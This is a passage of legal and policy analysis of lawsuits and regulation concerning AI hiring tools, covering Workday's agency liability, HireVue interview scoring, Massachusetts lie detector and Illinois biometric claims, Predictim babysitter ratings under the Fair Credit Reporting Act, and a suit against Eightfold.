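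Workday says the classes would cover millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years. Two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined the collective.

Its most concrete point comes from the applicants' own declarations, which describe the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had turned on at least one of Workday's AI features and nearly 500 that had not. The features can't have caused the rejections at employers that never used them. The comparison is less informative about the 112 that had turned them on, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected, and similar stories of rejection don't show whether older applicants passed at the same rate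 as younger ones.

Answering that question requires knowing applicants' ages. Workday points out that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained did not include it, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. This is a serious gap in the applicants' case, although the court's refusal to order production of customers' data helps to explain it. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

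### Is the vendor an agent or a toolmaker?

Chang's essay gives the fullest defence of the agency theory. Congress did not define "agent" in Title VII, and courts normally give undefined terms their established legal meaning. Under that meaning, an agent acts on someone else's behalf and under their control, with both parties' agreement. Chang argues that the theory survives the withdrawal of the EEOC's guidance on hiring software because this definition is much older than the guidance.

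Control is difficult to show because a hotel that buys a passion score can't inspect the vendor's model or direct how it grades each answer. Chang replies that the right to control is enough, even if the hotel seldom uses it. The hotel can switch the software off, change its settings, audit the results or overrule a score. Clients have similar control over professionals whose individual judgements they don't supervise.

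Workday argues that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It says its customers write the job postings and choose the features, and their recruiters decide whom to reject. It also relies on *Miller v. Maxwell's International*, a 1993 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin, held that individual supervisors are not personally liable as agents. Workday reads "any agent" as making employers liable for their agents, without making the agents themselves liable. Lin replied that *Miller* protected individuals with limited resources and did not address outside companies. Chang dismisses Workday's reading as a "regional outlier", which seems too confident because the Ninth Circuit has not yet decided the question.

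When a vendor only recommends candidates, as many do, Chang would ask how much weight recruiters give the recommendation in practice. The vendor would be an agent if recruiters almost never overrule it, but not if they treat it as one consideration among several. This test is sensible, but it gives Workday an argument against a class action. The same software could make a vendor an agent at a hotel that ignores everyone with a low score and a toolmaker at one that reads every application. Workday argues that a court would have to examine agency job by job.

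Chang also treats rejections within minutes as confirmation that Workday's AI acted alone. Such quick rejections suggest that no person read the application, but an employer's own rule could also cause them. For example, software set by an employer to reject anyone without a particular licence can do so at 1:50 a.m. with no AI involved.

Chang argues that agency liability would not make vendors' business unworkable, since staffing agencies have operated under it for decades. But a staffing agency knows whom it turned away, whereas Workday says its contracts stop it from looking freely at applicants' data. A vendor in that position can't easily check its customers' selection rates, though it could write contracts that allow this.

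### The vendor's model and the employer's settings

In her May 2025 order, Lin excluded people whom the software screened only on criteria the employer alone had chosen. If Dana's hotel asks whether applicants can work nights and tells the software to reject everyone who says no, the vendor is in the same position as the maker of the spreadsheet.

Dana was rejected both because the vendor gave her a low score for passion and because the hotel gave that score extra weight. Lin's definition excludes people screened *only* on the employer's criteria, so Dana could probably still argue that the vendor was an agent. The vendor would reply that she missed out on the interview because of the hotel's weights.

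An expert could test that reply by rescoring every applicant with different weights. Suppose 60% of men and 45% of women pass under the hotel's weights, but 58% of men and 56% of women pass when all three traits count equally. The hotel's decision to emphasise passion then accounts for most of the gap. The vendor would still have to explain why its passion scores differed between men and women.

Vendors of trait scores have a weaker argument than Workday that they merely supply a tool. Workday's Candidate Skills Match looks for skills that the employer has listed in a job posting. A hotel that asks for "passion" usually leaves the vendor to decide what the word means and which answers show it. But a vendor that trained its model on the hotel's ratings of staff could argue that it was reproducing the hotel's preferences. Judge Lin has deferred until later in the case the question of whether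 employers' preferences or Workday's algorithms caused any disparity.

Strydom recommends that employers record which AI features they turned on, what criteria they set and why. Such a record could hurt a hotel that chose its weights carelessly, but without one the hotel would have to justify its settings from memory, perhaps after the person who chose them had left.

### Indemnities and liability caps

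A contract between the hotel and the vendor can't stop Dana from suing either of them, but it can determine who bears the cost. An indemnity is a promise by one company to reimburse the other for certain losses. A liability cap limits how much a company must pay, and software contracts often set it at about a year's fees.

Suppose the hotel pays the vendor $50,000 a year, settles a claim for $600,000 and spends $200,000 on lawyers. An indemnity that covers the whole loss would pay the hotel $800,000. If the indemnity is capped at one year's fees, the hotel recovers $50,000 and bears the other $750,000. The vendor may also exclude claims that result from the customer's settings. The two companies would then have the same argument about Dana's weights as they would in court.

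Chang thinks this kind of bargaining is the right way to divide the risk, and notes that Workday already negotiates indemnities with its customers. Such bargaining is realistic for a large company with its own lawyers, but a hotel with 40 employees will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

The hotel can't count on discrimination law to make the vendor share the cost. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an airline liable under Title VII had no right to a contribution from the unions that had agreed to the discriminatory pay. An indemnity clause that makes the vendor cover all of the hotel's losses may also be unenforceable. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let a property company recover from its architect the full cost of violating disability-access and housing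 laws, because doing so would give companies less reason to comply. The case did not involve hiring, but a vendor could make the same argument against the hotel.

The hotel may therefore get more protection from a clause that entitles it to the vendor's validity studies and bias tests before it uses the scores. Workday's customers can't assume they will see its privileged tests, and an indemnity would not help a hotel show that a passion score is job-related.

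## HireVue: scoring recorded interviews

HireVue, a company based in Utah, sells employers software that records job interviews and can also score them. Applicants usually answer a set list of questions alone in front of a webcam. Scoring is optional, and a former HireVue executive told a court that most customers do not buy it. The Boston Globe (2023) reported that HireVue used AI to analyse about a third of its interviews. Applicants therefore can't assume that software scored their interviews, and HireVue has relied on this in its defence.

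### From faces to transcripts

HireVue's early scores drew on applicants' faces, voices and words. The company said each recording contained "thousands of data points", which it used to assess cognitive ability, personality, emotional intelligence and social aptitude. A later lawsuit against CVS, the US pharmacy chain, alleged that HireVue sent the recordings to Affectiva, a Boston company. Affectiva's software labelled movements such as smiles and smirks and inferred emotions such as joy, fear and contempt. Employers received either a single "employability" score or a report that rated each competency. The criteria, which HireVue often chose with the employer, could include "willingness to learn" and "personal stability".

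According to the original complaint in *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc.*, HireVue said that facial expressions could make up 29% of a score. If they counted for 29 points out of 100, an applicant who earned two-thirds of the other points could score between about 47 and 76, depending on how her facial expressions were rated.

HireVue announced on 12 January 2021 that it would stop relying on facial analysis. It said that software had become so much better at analysing language that the facial data no longer added much. In EPIC (2021), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US privacy group, reported that HireVue also acknowledged the public outcry. Both reasons are plausible, since HireVue had little reason to defend an unpopular feature that added little. But if the 29% figure is right, the first reason is awkward for HireVue, because either facial expressions had been useful until recently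 or some applicants had been losing marks for something that barely predicted job performance.

The more recent HireVue software that Liff and colleagues tested scores only the words in an applicant's answers. Smiles therefore no longer affect the score, and the company avoids the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work. Scoring only words also makes an accurate transcript essential.

### EPIC's complaint to the FTC

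EPIC asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate HireVue in November 2019 (EPIC, 2019). Its deception claim concerned HireVue's statement that it "does not use facial recognition technology". HireVue also said that it analysed "facial expressions" and "facial movements". EPIC's case page cites an FTC definition of facial recognition broad enough to include technology that merely detects the basic geometry of a face.

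HireVue could have answered that most people take "facial recognition" to mean identifying someone, which its software did not do. That is a reasonable defence against employers, who knew they were buying facial analysis. It is weaker against applicants, because an applicant who reads that a company does not use facial recognition might well conclude that its software will not measure her face.

EPIC also argued that judging applicants with secret algorithms was unfair, and called the tools unproven, invasive and prone to bias. EPIC had little direct evidence of how HireVue's scores performed. MIT Technology Review noted at the time that most companies refuse to release their data or explain their algorithms, which makes bias very difficult to prove. The complaint (reposted by the AI Incident Database) cited the FTC's 2019 action against Facebook over facial data. But unlike HireVue, Facebook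 was already subject to a 2011 FTC order.

The FTC has not announced any action on EPIC's complaint. HireVue dropped facial analysis 14 months after the filing, and the complaint may have contributed to that decision, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

### Baker v. CVS: an interview as a lie detector test

Brendan Baker applied for a supply-chain job with CVS in Massachusetts around January 2021. CVS gave him a HireVue interview and did not hire him. He sued CVS, but not HireVue, under a state law that bars employers from requiring applicants to take lie detector tests. Applicants in these interviews could be asked, for example, "What does integrity mean to you?" or what they would do if they saw someone cheating on a test.

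The Massachusetts definition of a lie detector test covers much more than the polygraph, which records signs such as pulse and breathing. It includes any other device, mechanism, instrument or written examination, as long as someone uses it or its results for one of three purposes:

- detecting deception
- verifying truthfulness
- giving a "diagnostic opinion" about a person's honesty

A test only has to *purport* to help with one of these, so an employer can't defend an honesty score by proving it accurate, and an applicant does not have to prove it inaccurate.

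The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 is narrower than Massachusetts law. It covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and similar devices, and the Labor Department's regulations exclude written honesty tests, including machine-scored ones. An honesty questionnaire that is lawful under the federal statute could therefore still be illegal in Massachusetts.

Baker relied heavily on HireVue's marketing. His *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) quotes a HireVue blog post saying that video interviews could help employers "scale your lie detection" and "screen out embellishers". Elsewhere, HireVue had described a conscientious employee as someone with "an innate sense of integrity and honor". A HireVue patent listed honesty, integrity, energy and enthusiasm among more than 20 competencies that an interview might cover. However, HireVue's statements did not show that CVS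 had asked for an honesty score.

CVS did not use that argument in its motion to dismiss, which challenged only Baker's separate claim about a missing notice. Massachusetts requires every job application to state that lie detector tests are unlawful, and Baker said CVS's did not. CVS argued that applicants had no right to sue over the notice and that its absence had not harmed Baker.

In *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation* (2024), Judge Patti Saris rejected both arguments. Under the statute, "any person aggrieved" by a violation of one subsection can sue, and that subsection includes the notice requirement. On harm, CVS relied on *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a 2021 Supreme Court case in which consumers had received the information they were owed, but in the wrong format. Baker said he had received no notice at all and would have refused the interview if he had known it was a lie detector test.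 Saris thought a notice would have made him look at the interview more critically. She added that applicants who never took a HireVue interview might not be able to sue.

CVS settled in July 2024, according to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024), so the court never decided whether a HireVue interview was a lie detector test. Within two months, Baker's lawyers filed two more proposed class actions against retailers over missing notices.

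The statute sets minimum damages of $500 for each violation. If CVS had unlawfully interviewed 10,000 people, it would have owed at least $5 million, and possibly twice that if each missing notice were a separate violation. The law firm Littler notes that courts have not yet defined "each such violation".

### What the employer wanted to know

Mozart Saint Cyr made a similar claim against JPMorgan, the US bank, after taking a HireVue interview. He alleged that the software analysed his language, tone and facial cues and could evaluate traits including integrity, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. A federal judge dismissed the claim in October 2025. Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Employment* (2025) reproduces the judge's reasoning, which was based on why JPMorgan used the interview rather than what HireVue's software could do.

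The judge gave the example of an employer that gives applicants an IQ test because it believes people with certain IQs are deceitful. That employer would probably break the law, even if the belief was silly. By the same logic, an employer that used HireVue for a purpose other than detecting deceit would not break the law, even if HireVue had advertised lie detection. HireVue tailored its criteria to each customer, so its advertising was weak evidence of what JPMorgan wanted to know.

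This is a sensible reading of a statute that defines a lie detector by its purpose, especially as violations can be crimes. But applicants seldom see an employer's scoring criteria, and without those criteria they may not be able to keep a lawsuit going long enough to obtain them. Saint Cyr appealed to the First Circuit. Cullen (2026) reported in *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law* that the judges appeared doubtful at a July 2026 hearing that the tool was a lie detector. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

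An employer's own statements can provide evidence that an assessment tests honesty. Amazon's "Workstyle Assessment" asks applicants about planning, persistence, reliability and emotional awareness, according to The Employer Handbook's *Is Your Hiring Assessment a Lie Detector in Disguise?*. None of those is honesty, but Amazon also told applicants that it used "mechanisms to detect suspicious test behavior and responses", including attempts to plagiarise or fabricate, and that these could affect future applications. In February 2026, Judge William Young held that Justin Korn, a former applicant, had plausibly described a lie detector test, HR Dive reported.

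Young's decision only lets the case continue. Amazon may be able to show that it was checking whether applicants had done their own work rather than whether they were honest people. The word "fabricate" will be harder to explain than "plagiarise", because it could refer to the truth of the answers.

Two other rulings limit the statute. In the same month, a Massachusetts judge dismissed a suit against AT&T, holding that telling applicants to answer honestly does not turn an assessment into a lie detector test (Manganis (2026), *AT&T Wins Toss Of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims*). In December 2025, a state judge in Boston dismissed several suits against retailers over missing notices because the applicants had not shown any tangible harm (Pat Murphy (2025), *Judge: job applicants can't sue over lie detector violation*). Baker had a stronger argument because he said he took the interview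 as a result of the missing notice.

### Would "respect" or "passion" count?

An employer that orders a score called "integrity" gives applicants some of the evidence that Saint Cyr lacked, because integrity is commonly understood to include honesty. A score called "communication skills" suggests an ordinary, lawful purpose. The label isn't decisive, though. An employer that renamed its integrity score "communication skills" but still used it to reject suspected liars would have the same unlawful purpose. A bank that defined integrity as following its security procedures could defend its score more easily.

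Scoring "respect" is probably safe if it means treating people considerately, since someone can be honest and rude. Kronos claimed that the test Vicky Sandy took at Kroger measured "showing respect", and its description of that quality had nothing to do with lying. The risk would increase if the scoring instructions defined respect as including telling customers the truth.

"Passion" is less straightforward. Suppose Dana says in her interview that she has always wanted to work in hotels. The vendor could score her highly because she describes relevant experience, or because similar applicants stayed in their jobs for years. Neither method judges her honesty. But if the software uses her voice to decide whether she means it, the vendor is arguably verifying the truth of what she said. A vendor that promises to find "genuine" passion therefore takes a risk it could avoid by promising to predict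 how long people will stay. This argument extends the Massachusetts cases, and no court appears to have ruled on a score for either quality.

The Employer Handbook advises employers not to describe personality tests as verifying truthfulness, in marketing or in internal documents. That advice is sound only if the description they use instead is accurate. Scores with very different labels can also be similar. In Liff and colleagues' data, HireVue's scores for different competencies overlapped heavily, so an employer might reject many of the same people whichever label it chose, but its legal risk could still depend on the label.

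### Deyerler v. HireVue: face scans in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 regulates the collection of physical identifiers, including voiceprints and scans of face geometry. An applicant can sue under it without showing that the software was biased or that the employer would otherwise have hired her. In 2022, six Illinois residents sued HireVue under the act over their interviews. Because they sued the vendor directly, they did not have to prove that it was the employers' agent, as Derek Mobley must.

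In *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc* (2024), Judge Jeremy Daniel of the federal court in Chicago let three of their four claims continue.

| What BIPA requires | What the applicants alleged | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy on keeping and destroying the data | HireVue had no public policy | Continues |
| Get consent before collecting the data | HireVue scanned their faces without it | Continues |
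| Do not sell or profit from the data | Customers paid HireVue for its software | Dismissed |
| Do not disclose the data without consent | HireVue passed it to data-storage companies | Continues |

The third claim failed because selling software is different from selling applicants' data, and because the applicants had not explained how they were individually harmed.

HireVue first argued that an Illinois court had no power over it. Daniel disagreed because HireVue had knowingly sold its software to a health insurer based in Chicago, which used it to interview one of the six. HireVue then argued that a later Illinois law on AI video interviews had replaced BIPA for its product, but Daniel saw no reason a company could not comply with both. HireVue also invoked BIPA's exemption for financial institutions, arguing that the insurer was one. Daniel called this argument "apparently novel" and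 left it for later.

In its best defence, HireVue said that nine of the ten interviews in the complaint had collected no visual data, according to Bloomberg Law's *HireVue Attempts to Escape Biometrics Suit Over AI Interviews* (2022). HireVue's former executive added that only Max Ellithorpe, the insurer's applicant, had taken an interview with the scoring software. If that was right, most of the applicants had no scan to sue over. But Daniel could not consider this evidence when deciding whether the complaint stated a valid claim.

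The applicants revised their complaint, and Daniel again refused to dismiss it. Two months later, in January 2026, the three remaining applicants and HireVue agreed to end the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026). The court never decided whether HireVue had scanned anyone's face unlawfully.

BIPA allows damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In a 2023 case against the restaurant chain White Castle, the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation, although judges could award less than the maximum. Illinois amended the law in August 2024 so that a person can recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier by the same method.

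Suppose a vendor negligently scans 10,000 applicants' faces without consent, once for each of five recorded answers. The applicants could have claimed up to $50 million (5 × $1,000 × 10,000) under the 2023 ruling, but the amendment limits them to $10 million. The change makes a bigger difference to employers that scan workers' fingerprints at every shift, because most applicants take only one interview. Federal trial judges disagreed about whether the amendment applied to suits filed before August 2024, such as *Deyerler*.

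A vendor that scores only transcripts faces much less risk under BIPA, because a transcript contains no voiceprint or face geometry. The vendor may still need consent if its transcription software identifies speakers by their voices.

### The interview at Intuit

D.K., a Pawnee woman who is Deaf and speaks English with a deaf accent, had worked seasonally since 2019 for Intuit, a US financial software company. According to New England Biz Law Update's *Deaf woman alleges AI bias in video interview process* (2025), she received good reviews and bonuses, and her manager encouraged her to apply for a promotion to seasonal manager. The application required a HireVue interview.

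D.K. says she asked for human-made captions so that she could follow the instructions and questions, and that Intuit refused. Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025) reports her allegations that some of the audio had no captions and that the software could not accurately transcribe her speech. Intuit did not promote her. Proskauer's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool* describes the feedback she allegedly received from HireVue as AI-generated. The feedback included advice to practise active listening. The Kronos report on Vicky Sandy had similarly marked her down for listening.

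The ACLU, Public Justice and two other partners filed a complaint for D.K. with the EEOC and the Colorado Civil Rights Division on 19 March 2025 (Public Justice, 2025). They accuse Intuit of failing to accommodate her and of using a selection method that discriminated by disability and race (ACLU, 2025). They also accuse HireVue of violating Colorado law by aiding and abetting that discrimination. This gives D.K. another way to hold HireVue liable. She would not have to show that HireVue was Intuit's agent, but she would have to show that Intuit discriminated and that HireVue helped it do so.

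Both companies called the complaint meritless. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants, and HireVue said Intuit had not used its AI scoring for the interview. If HireVue is right, inaccurate speech recognition could not have lowered an AI score, and D.K. would need another explanation for the feedback. Her claim about captions would be largely unaffected, because she needed to understand the questions regardless of whether a person or a program judged her answers.

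If HireVue's software did score the interview, an expert could have a person transcribe D.K.'s recording and then compare the scores for the human and automatic transcripts. A higher score for the human transcript would be good evidence that the software had penalised her speech. General research on how well speech recognition works for deaf speakers could support the claim but could not show what happened in her interview. Neither agency appears to have announced a decision.

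## Predictim: ratings of babysitters' respect and attitude

Predictim, a California start-up, sold parents ratings of babysitters in late 2018. Its software scanned a sitter's posts on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram and rated the sitter for bullying, disrespectful attitude, explicit content and drug use on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the riskiest. The service lasted about two months, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on it. But Predictim sold judgements of people's character to customers deciding whether to hire them, which is close to what Congress set out to regulate in the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA).

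### Two sitters and a comedian

*Wanted*, a November 2018 Washington Post article by Harwell, described a Predictim scan that Jessie Battaglia, a mother near Los Angeles, bought while looking for a babysitter for her one-year-old son. Scans started at $24.99. The candidate, 24-year-old Malissa Nielsen, was rated a "very low risk" for drug abuse but got 2 out of 5 for bullying, harassment, being "disrespectful" and having a "bad attitude". Predictim gave no reasons. Battaglia had thought Nielsen trustworthy and now wondered why she was a 2 and not a 1.

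Nielsen had consented to scans for two families. She thought the parents would look through her accounts themselves, and did not realise that software would assess her personality. Predictim told sitters by email that the parent could not hire them until they completed the request. It sent the results only to the parents, who did not have to share them.

Brian Merchant, a Gizmodo reporter, then bought scans of seven people, including his son's babysitter, Kianah Stover. According to Gizmodo's *Predictim Claims Its AI Can Flag ‘Risky’ Babysitters*, Stover got 3 for disrespectful attitude and 2 for bullying. Merchant's friend Nick Rutherford, a comedian who fills his Twitter feed with swearing and obscene jokes about politicians, got 2 for disrespect and the best mark in the other three categories. Stover is Black and Rutherford is white. The posts Predictim flagged as disrespectful included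 Stover's jokes about her make-up and the legal system, and a retweet about not caring for the TV drama *Grey's Anatomy*.

Two people's scores cannot establish racial bias, and another Black friend of Merchant's, whose posts were consistently positive, got the lowest risk rating. The comparison is better evidence about the ratings' validity. Most people would consider insulting a politician more disrespectful than joking about a television programme, but the software gave Stover the worse rating.

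Predictim's founders, Sal Parsa and Joel Simonoff, said they had removed race, sex and other protected characteristics from the training data. Simonoff said the software converted each post into numbers that represented its context, and a neural network then classified the post as, for example, aggressive or polite. Other models turned those classifications into risk levels. The founders would not say where their training data came from. Deleting race from the data does not prevent either of the problems that Kristian Lum, a statistician who had not examined the software, described to Gizmodo. She said the software might have learned to associate Black people's ways of speaking with disrespect, or copied people who had labelled Black users as disrespectful.

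The founders also relied on human review. In CBS News' *AI babysitting service Predictim vows to stay online*, Parsa said a trained analyst checked every medium or high rating, and parents saw examples of the posts behind it. If so, an analyst had checked Stover's 3 and left it unchanged. Simonoff defended that rating by saying someone might find Stover's posts disrespectful, but this is at least as true of Rutherford's posts. Nielsen's 2 could still worry a parent, though it was too low to trigger a review or an explanation.

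### How the service ended

Daily Herald's *Facebook, Twitter crack down on AI babysitter-rating service* reports that Facebook had already limited Predictim's access to its data, because Facebook banned developers from using personal data to evaluate people for hiring. Twitter then cut off the tools that would let Predictim analyse tweets in bulk. Parsa replied that the company would keep using public posts. Brad Shear, a Maryland lawyer, said the service also appeared to break laws against employers demanding access to applicants' social-media accounts. Twenty-six states may have had such laws. Parsa called the service "perfectly legal".

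By the time Merchant tried the service, Predictim had stopped asking sitters for permission because many parents were uncomfortable requesting it. This probably reduced the problem Shear had raised, since nobody was demanding access any more, but it made the service harder to reconcile with the FCRA.

In December, Harwell's *AI start-up that screens babysitters halts launch, citing heavy backlash* reported that Predictim had stopped new scans, offered refunds and postponed its full launch indefinitely. In a statement that Gizmodo reproduced, the company said people wanted better ways to make decisions "where character, reputation, and trustworthiness are important" and promised, "we will be back". The service does not appear to have returned.

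### When a rating is a consumer report

The FCRA covers character because credit bureaus used to sell information about it to customers that included insurers and employers. EPIC's *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)* describes how the bureaus' investigators collected neighbours' gossip about people's drinking and sexual orientation, and sometimes invented damaging details.

Under the U.S. Code, information about a person is a consumer report if it meets three conditions:

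- It comes from a consumer reporting agency, which is anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates such information for others, usually for a fee.
- It bears on the person's credit or on their "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living".
- Someone uses it, expects to use it or collected it as a factor in deciding whether the person is eligible for employment, credit, insurance or another listed purpose.

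Predictim evaluated posts for money and sent the results to parents, and its rating for disrespectful attitude concerns character. The definition does not require the information to be accurate, so a rating that "may or may not reflect the sitter's actual attributes", as Parsa told the Post, is still a report on character. A parent who read Nielsen's tweets herself would have no duties under the FCRA, because she would not be using an agency.

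Only the third condition is in doubt, because it depends on whether a parent who hires a sitter is an employer. The statute's definition of a "person" includes individuals as well as companies, so an employer does not have to be a business. But "employment purposes" means evaluating someone for work "as an employee". A nanny who works set hours under the parents' instructions fits that description well, but a student who babysits for several families on occasional evenings may be an independent contractor.

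FTC staff concluded in an opinion letter, which Farella Braun + Martel's *Are you background checking your contractors* dates to 1998, that a trucking company's checks on independent drivers were for employment purposes. They reached this conclusion even though the requester had compared the company to a homeowner who checks an electrician's record before hiring him to rewire the house, and who surely need not comply with the FCRA. SHRM's *Does the FCRA Apply to Background Checks for Independent Contractors?* reports that several courts have since held that checks on contractors are not for employment purposes. Parents who hire a regular nanny therefore probably count as employers, but parents who book an occasional sitter may not.

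That uncertainty protected Predictim less than it protected any one parent. A rating can be a consumer report if the company expects customers to use it for employment, and Predictim very likely expected some of its customers to hire a regular nanny. A vendor that scores receptionists for a hotel chain cannot rely on that uncertainty.

### The duties in order

*People Analytics and the Regulation of Information*, a 2016 law-review article by Kim and Hanson, describes the FCRA as largely procedural. The table combines their account with the FTC's guidance for vendors, *When is an employment background screening company a "consumer reporting agency"?*

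| Stage | Vendor's duties | Employer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Permissible purpose | Verify who the customer is and why it wants the report | Certify that it will use the report only for hiring or another employment decision, follow the FCRA and not discriminate unlawfully |
| Disclosure and permission | Get the employer's certification that it has done this | Tell the applicant about the report in a separate document and get her written permission |
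| Accuracy | Follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" | None |
| Before a rejection | Supply the employer with a summary of applicants' rights | Give the applicant notice, a copy of the report and the summary |
| After a rejection | Give her another copy if she asks within 60 days | Tell her about the decision, the vendor's contact details and her right to dispute the report |
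| Access and dispute | Show her her file, investigate what she disputes and tell her the result | None |

If the FCRA applied, Predictim and its customers seem to have missed several of these steps. In the version Merchant used, nobody asked the sitter for permission. The earlier email was probably inadequate too, because it asked Nielsen for access to her accounts but apparently did not explain that the parent would receive a report on her personality. A parent who wanted to reject her partly because of the rating of 2 would have had to show her the report first.

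These duties are hard to enforce against a parent who doesn't call back, since the sitter may never learn that a rating existed. Kim and Hanson also note that applicants can sue if they weren't given notice before the decision, but not if they weren't given notice after it.

### Social Intelligence and Spokeo

Predictim had little reason to think that social-media posts fell outside the FCRA. Seven years earlier, the FTC had investigated Social Intelligence, which sold employers reports on applicants' public posts. In a letter to the company, *Social Intelligence Corporation*, FTC official Mithal (2011) wrote that it was a consumer reporting agency and had to take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy. Social Intelligence already required employers to tell applicants about adverse decisions and offer a way to dispute them, according to MediaPost's *FTC*. The letter gave only the staff's view,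 and the agency closed the investigation without deciding whether the company had broken the law.

Spokeo, a data broker, merged information from social networks and hundreds of other sources into profiles that could include a person's hobbies, religion and photos. In its *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction and Other Relief* (2012), filed for the FTC, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Spokeo had marketed these profiles to recruiters with the slogan "Explore Beyond the Resume" and had not checked its customers' purposes or followed reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy. Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle, without admitting a violation. The FTC called it the agency's first case about selling social-media data for employment screening.

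In 2010, Spokeo changed its terms of service to say that it was not a consumer reporting agency and that customers must not use its profiles for purposes the FCRA covers. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Spokeo did nothing to make sure existing customers obeyed. Kim and Hanson describe a similar FTC case against Filiquarian, whose app searched criminal records. The FTC said the disclaimer on Filiquarian's website did not excuse the company from complying with the FCRA.

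A few days after Merchant began his test, a similar warning appeared on Predictim's dashboard, saying that Predictim was not a consumer reporting agency and that customers could not use its ratings to make employment decisions. This disclaimer was even less convincing than Spokeo's, because Spokeo's profiles had other uses, while Predictim existed to help parents choose sitters. A better argument for Predictim would have been that it sold to families, whereas Spokeo sold to professional recruiters.

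### Disputing an opinion

The FCRA requires a vendor to take the care that a reasonably prudent person would take, so a vendor is not liable for every mistake. Kim and Hanson illustrate this standard with two appeals-court decisions from 1982. In *Thompson*, an agency had let its computer add information to a person's file without adequately checking that it was about that person. In *Bryant*, the court held that an agency can't simply repeat what creditors tell it.

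Both rules would help a sitter if Predictim had scanned the wrong person's account. It could have done so because it found people by name, city and email address. Humantic AI made a similar mistake with one student's profile.

Stover disagreed with Predictim about what her posts meant. She had written or shared them, but said the software failed to detect her sarcasm. She could perhaps argue that a report was misleading if it treated retweets as her own words. To have the rating of 3 removed, she would have to show that it was inaccurate, and Predictim could reply that its model had produced exactly that rating.

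Stover's best answer would be that "disrespectful attitude" describes her, not the model. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which shares responsibility for enforcing the FCRA, says in its *Comment on Request for Information on Automated Worker Surveillance and Management* (2023) that consumer reporting agencies must correct or delete information that is inaccurate, incomplete or unverifiable. If Predictim had no evidence that its ratings distinguished respectful sitters from disrespectful ones, it could not have verified the rating of 3.

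This is a good argument, but a court might hesitate to accept it because it could require vendors to delete any disputed trait score that lacks evidence of validity. The FTC guidance's examples of poor accuracy all concern criminal records, such as convictions that belong to someone else or appear twice. A court could decide that the duty covers facts of that kind but not a vendor's opinions.

Stover might also have trouble getting the score from the vendor. The U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers* lets a person see the information in her file but does not require an agency to disclose "any other risk scores or predictors". Predictim called its scores risk ratings, so it could have tried to give her the flagged tweets and withhold the score of 3. The employer's duty to give her a copy of the report before rejecting her is more useful to her, because that copy should include whatever score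 the employer saw.

Dana, the hotel applicant with a 2 for passion, would have the same problem. She could use the recording to prove a mistake in the vendor's transcript, such as "I'd loathe it" where she said "I'd love it". But if the transcript is correct and the software still gives her a 2, she can't dispute the score the same way, because there is no equivalent record of how passionate she is.

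Kim and Hanson conclude that the FCRA's procedural approach is "clearly inapt" for this kind of data. A vendor could get Stover's permission, show her the report, investigate her complaint and still sell her score of 3. The statute doesn't stop an employer from relying on the score irrationally or unfairly, and an applicant who suspects racial bias would have to turn to discrimination law.

Their conclusion undervalues disclosure. Nielsen told the Post that she would have wanted to investigate her rating if she had known about it. A sitter who sees the flagged posts can explain the joke to the parent, and an applicant who sees her score has something to base a discrimination claim on.

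A babysitter needs to see her report early because, as EPIC notes, applicants may lose the job before they can correct a report. People have complained to the CFPB about disputes that took more than 30 or even 45 days, and few parents would wait that long for a babysitter.

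## Kistler v. Eightfold: whether a hiring score is a consumer report

No court decided whether Predictim's ratings were consumer reports. Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, raised the same question on 20 January 2026 when they sued Eightfold AI, a much larger California vendor whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal. They claim that Eightfold sells employers reports on applicants without following the FCRA, not that its software is biased, so it could be liable even if every score were fair and accurate.

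Eightfold moved the case from a state court to the federal court for Northern California and asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss it. She heard arguments on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled by about the end of that month, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), and no later decision appears to have been reported. Her ruling will decide only whether the applicants' allegations, if true, would amount to a violation.

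### The applicants' account

In Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), the applicants allege that Eightfold collects social-media profiles, location data, cookies, and records of internet and device activity. They say it combines these with CVs, employers' personnel data, and material from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub. They also quote Eightfold's privacy policy, which covers inferences about a person's "behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes".

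The result is a Match Score, which runs from 0 to 5 in half-point steps and lets employers rank the applicants for a job. An Eightfold engineer has described three stages:

1. A language model compares the CV with the job description by meaning. It can recognise, for example, that a machine-learning engineer at a financial technology company and a data scientist at an insurer may do similar work.
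2. The software calculates more specific features, such as overlap in skills, fit with the job's seniority, and resemblance to the hiring manager and to high performers in the same job.
3. Another model blends these features into a prediction of the candidate's "likelihood of success". It learned from tens of millions of earlier pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes.

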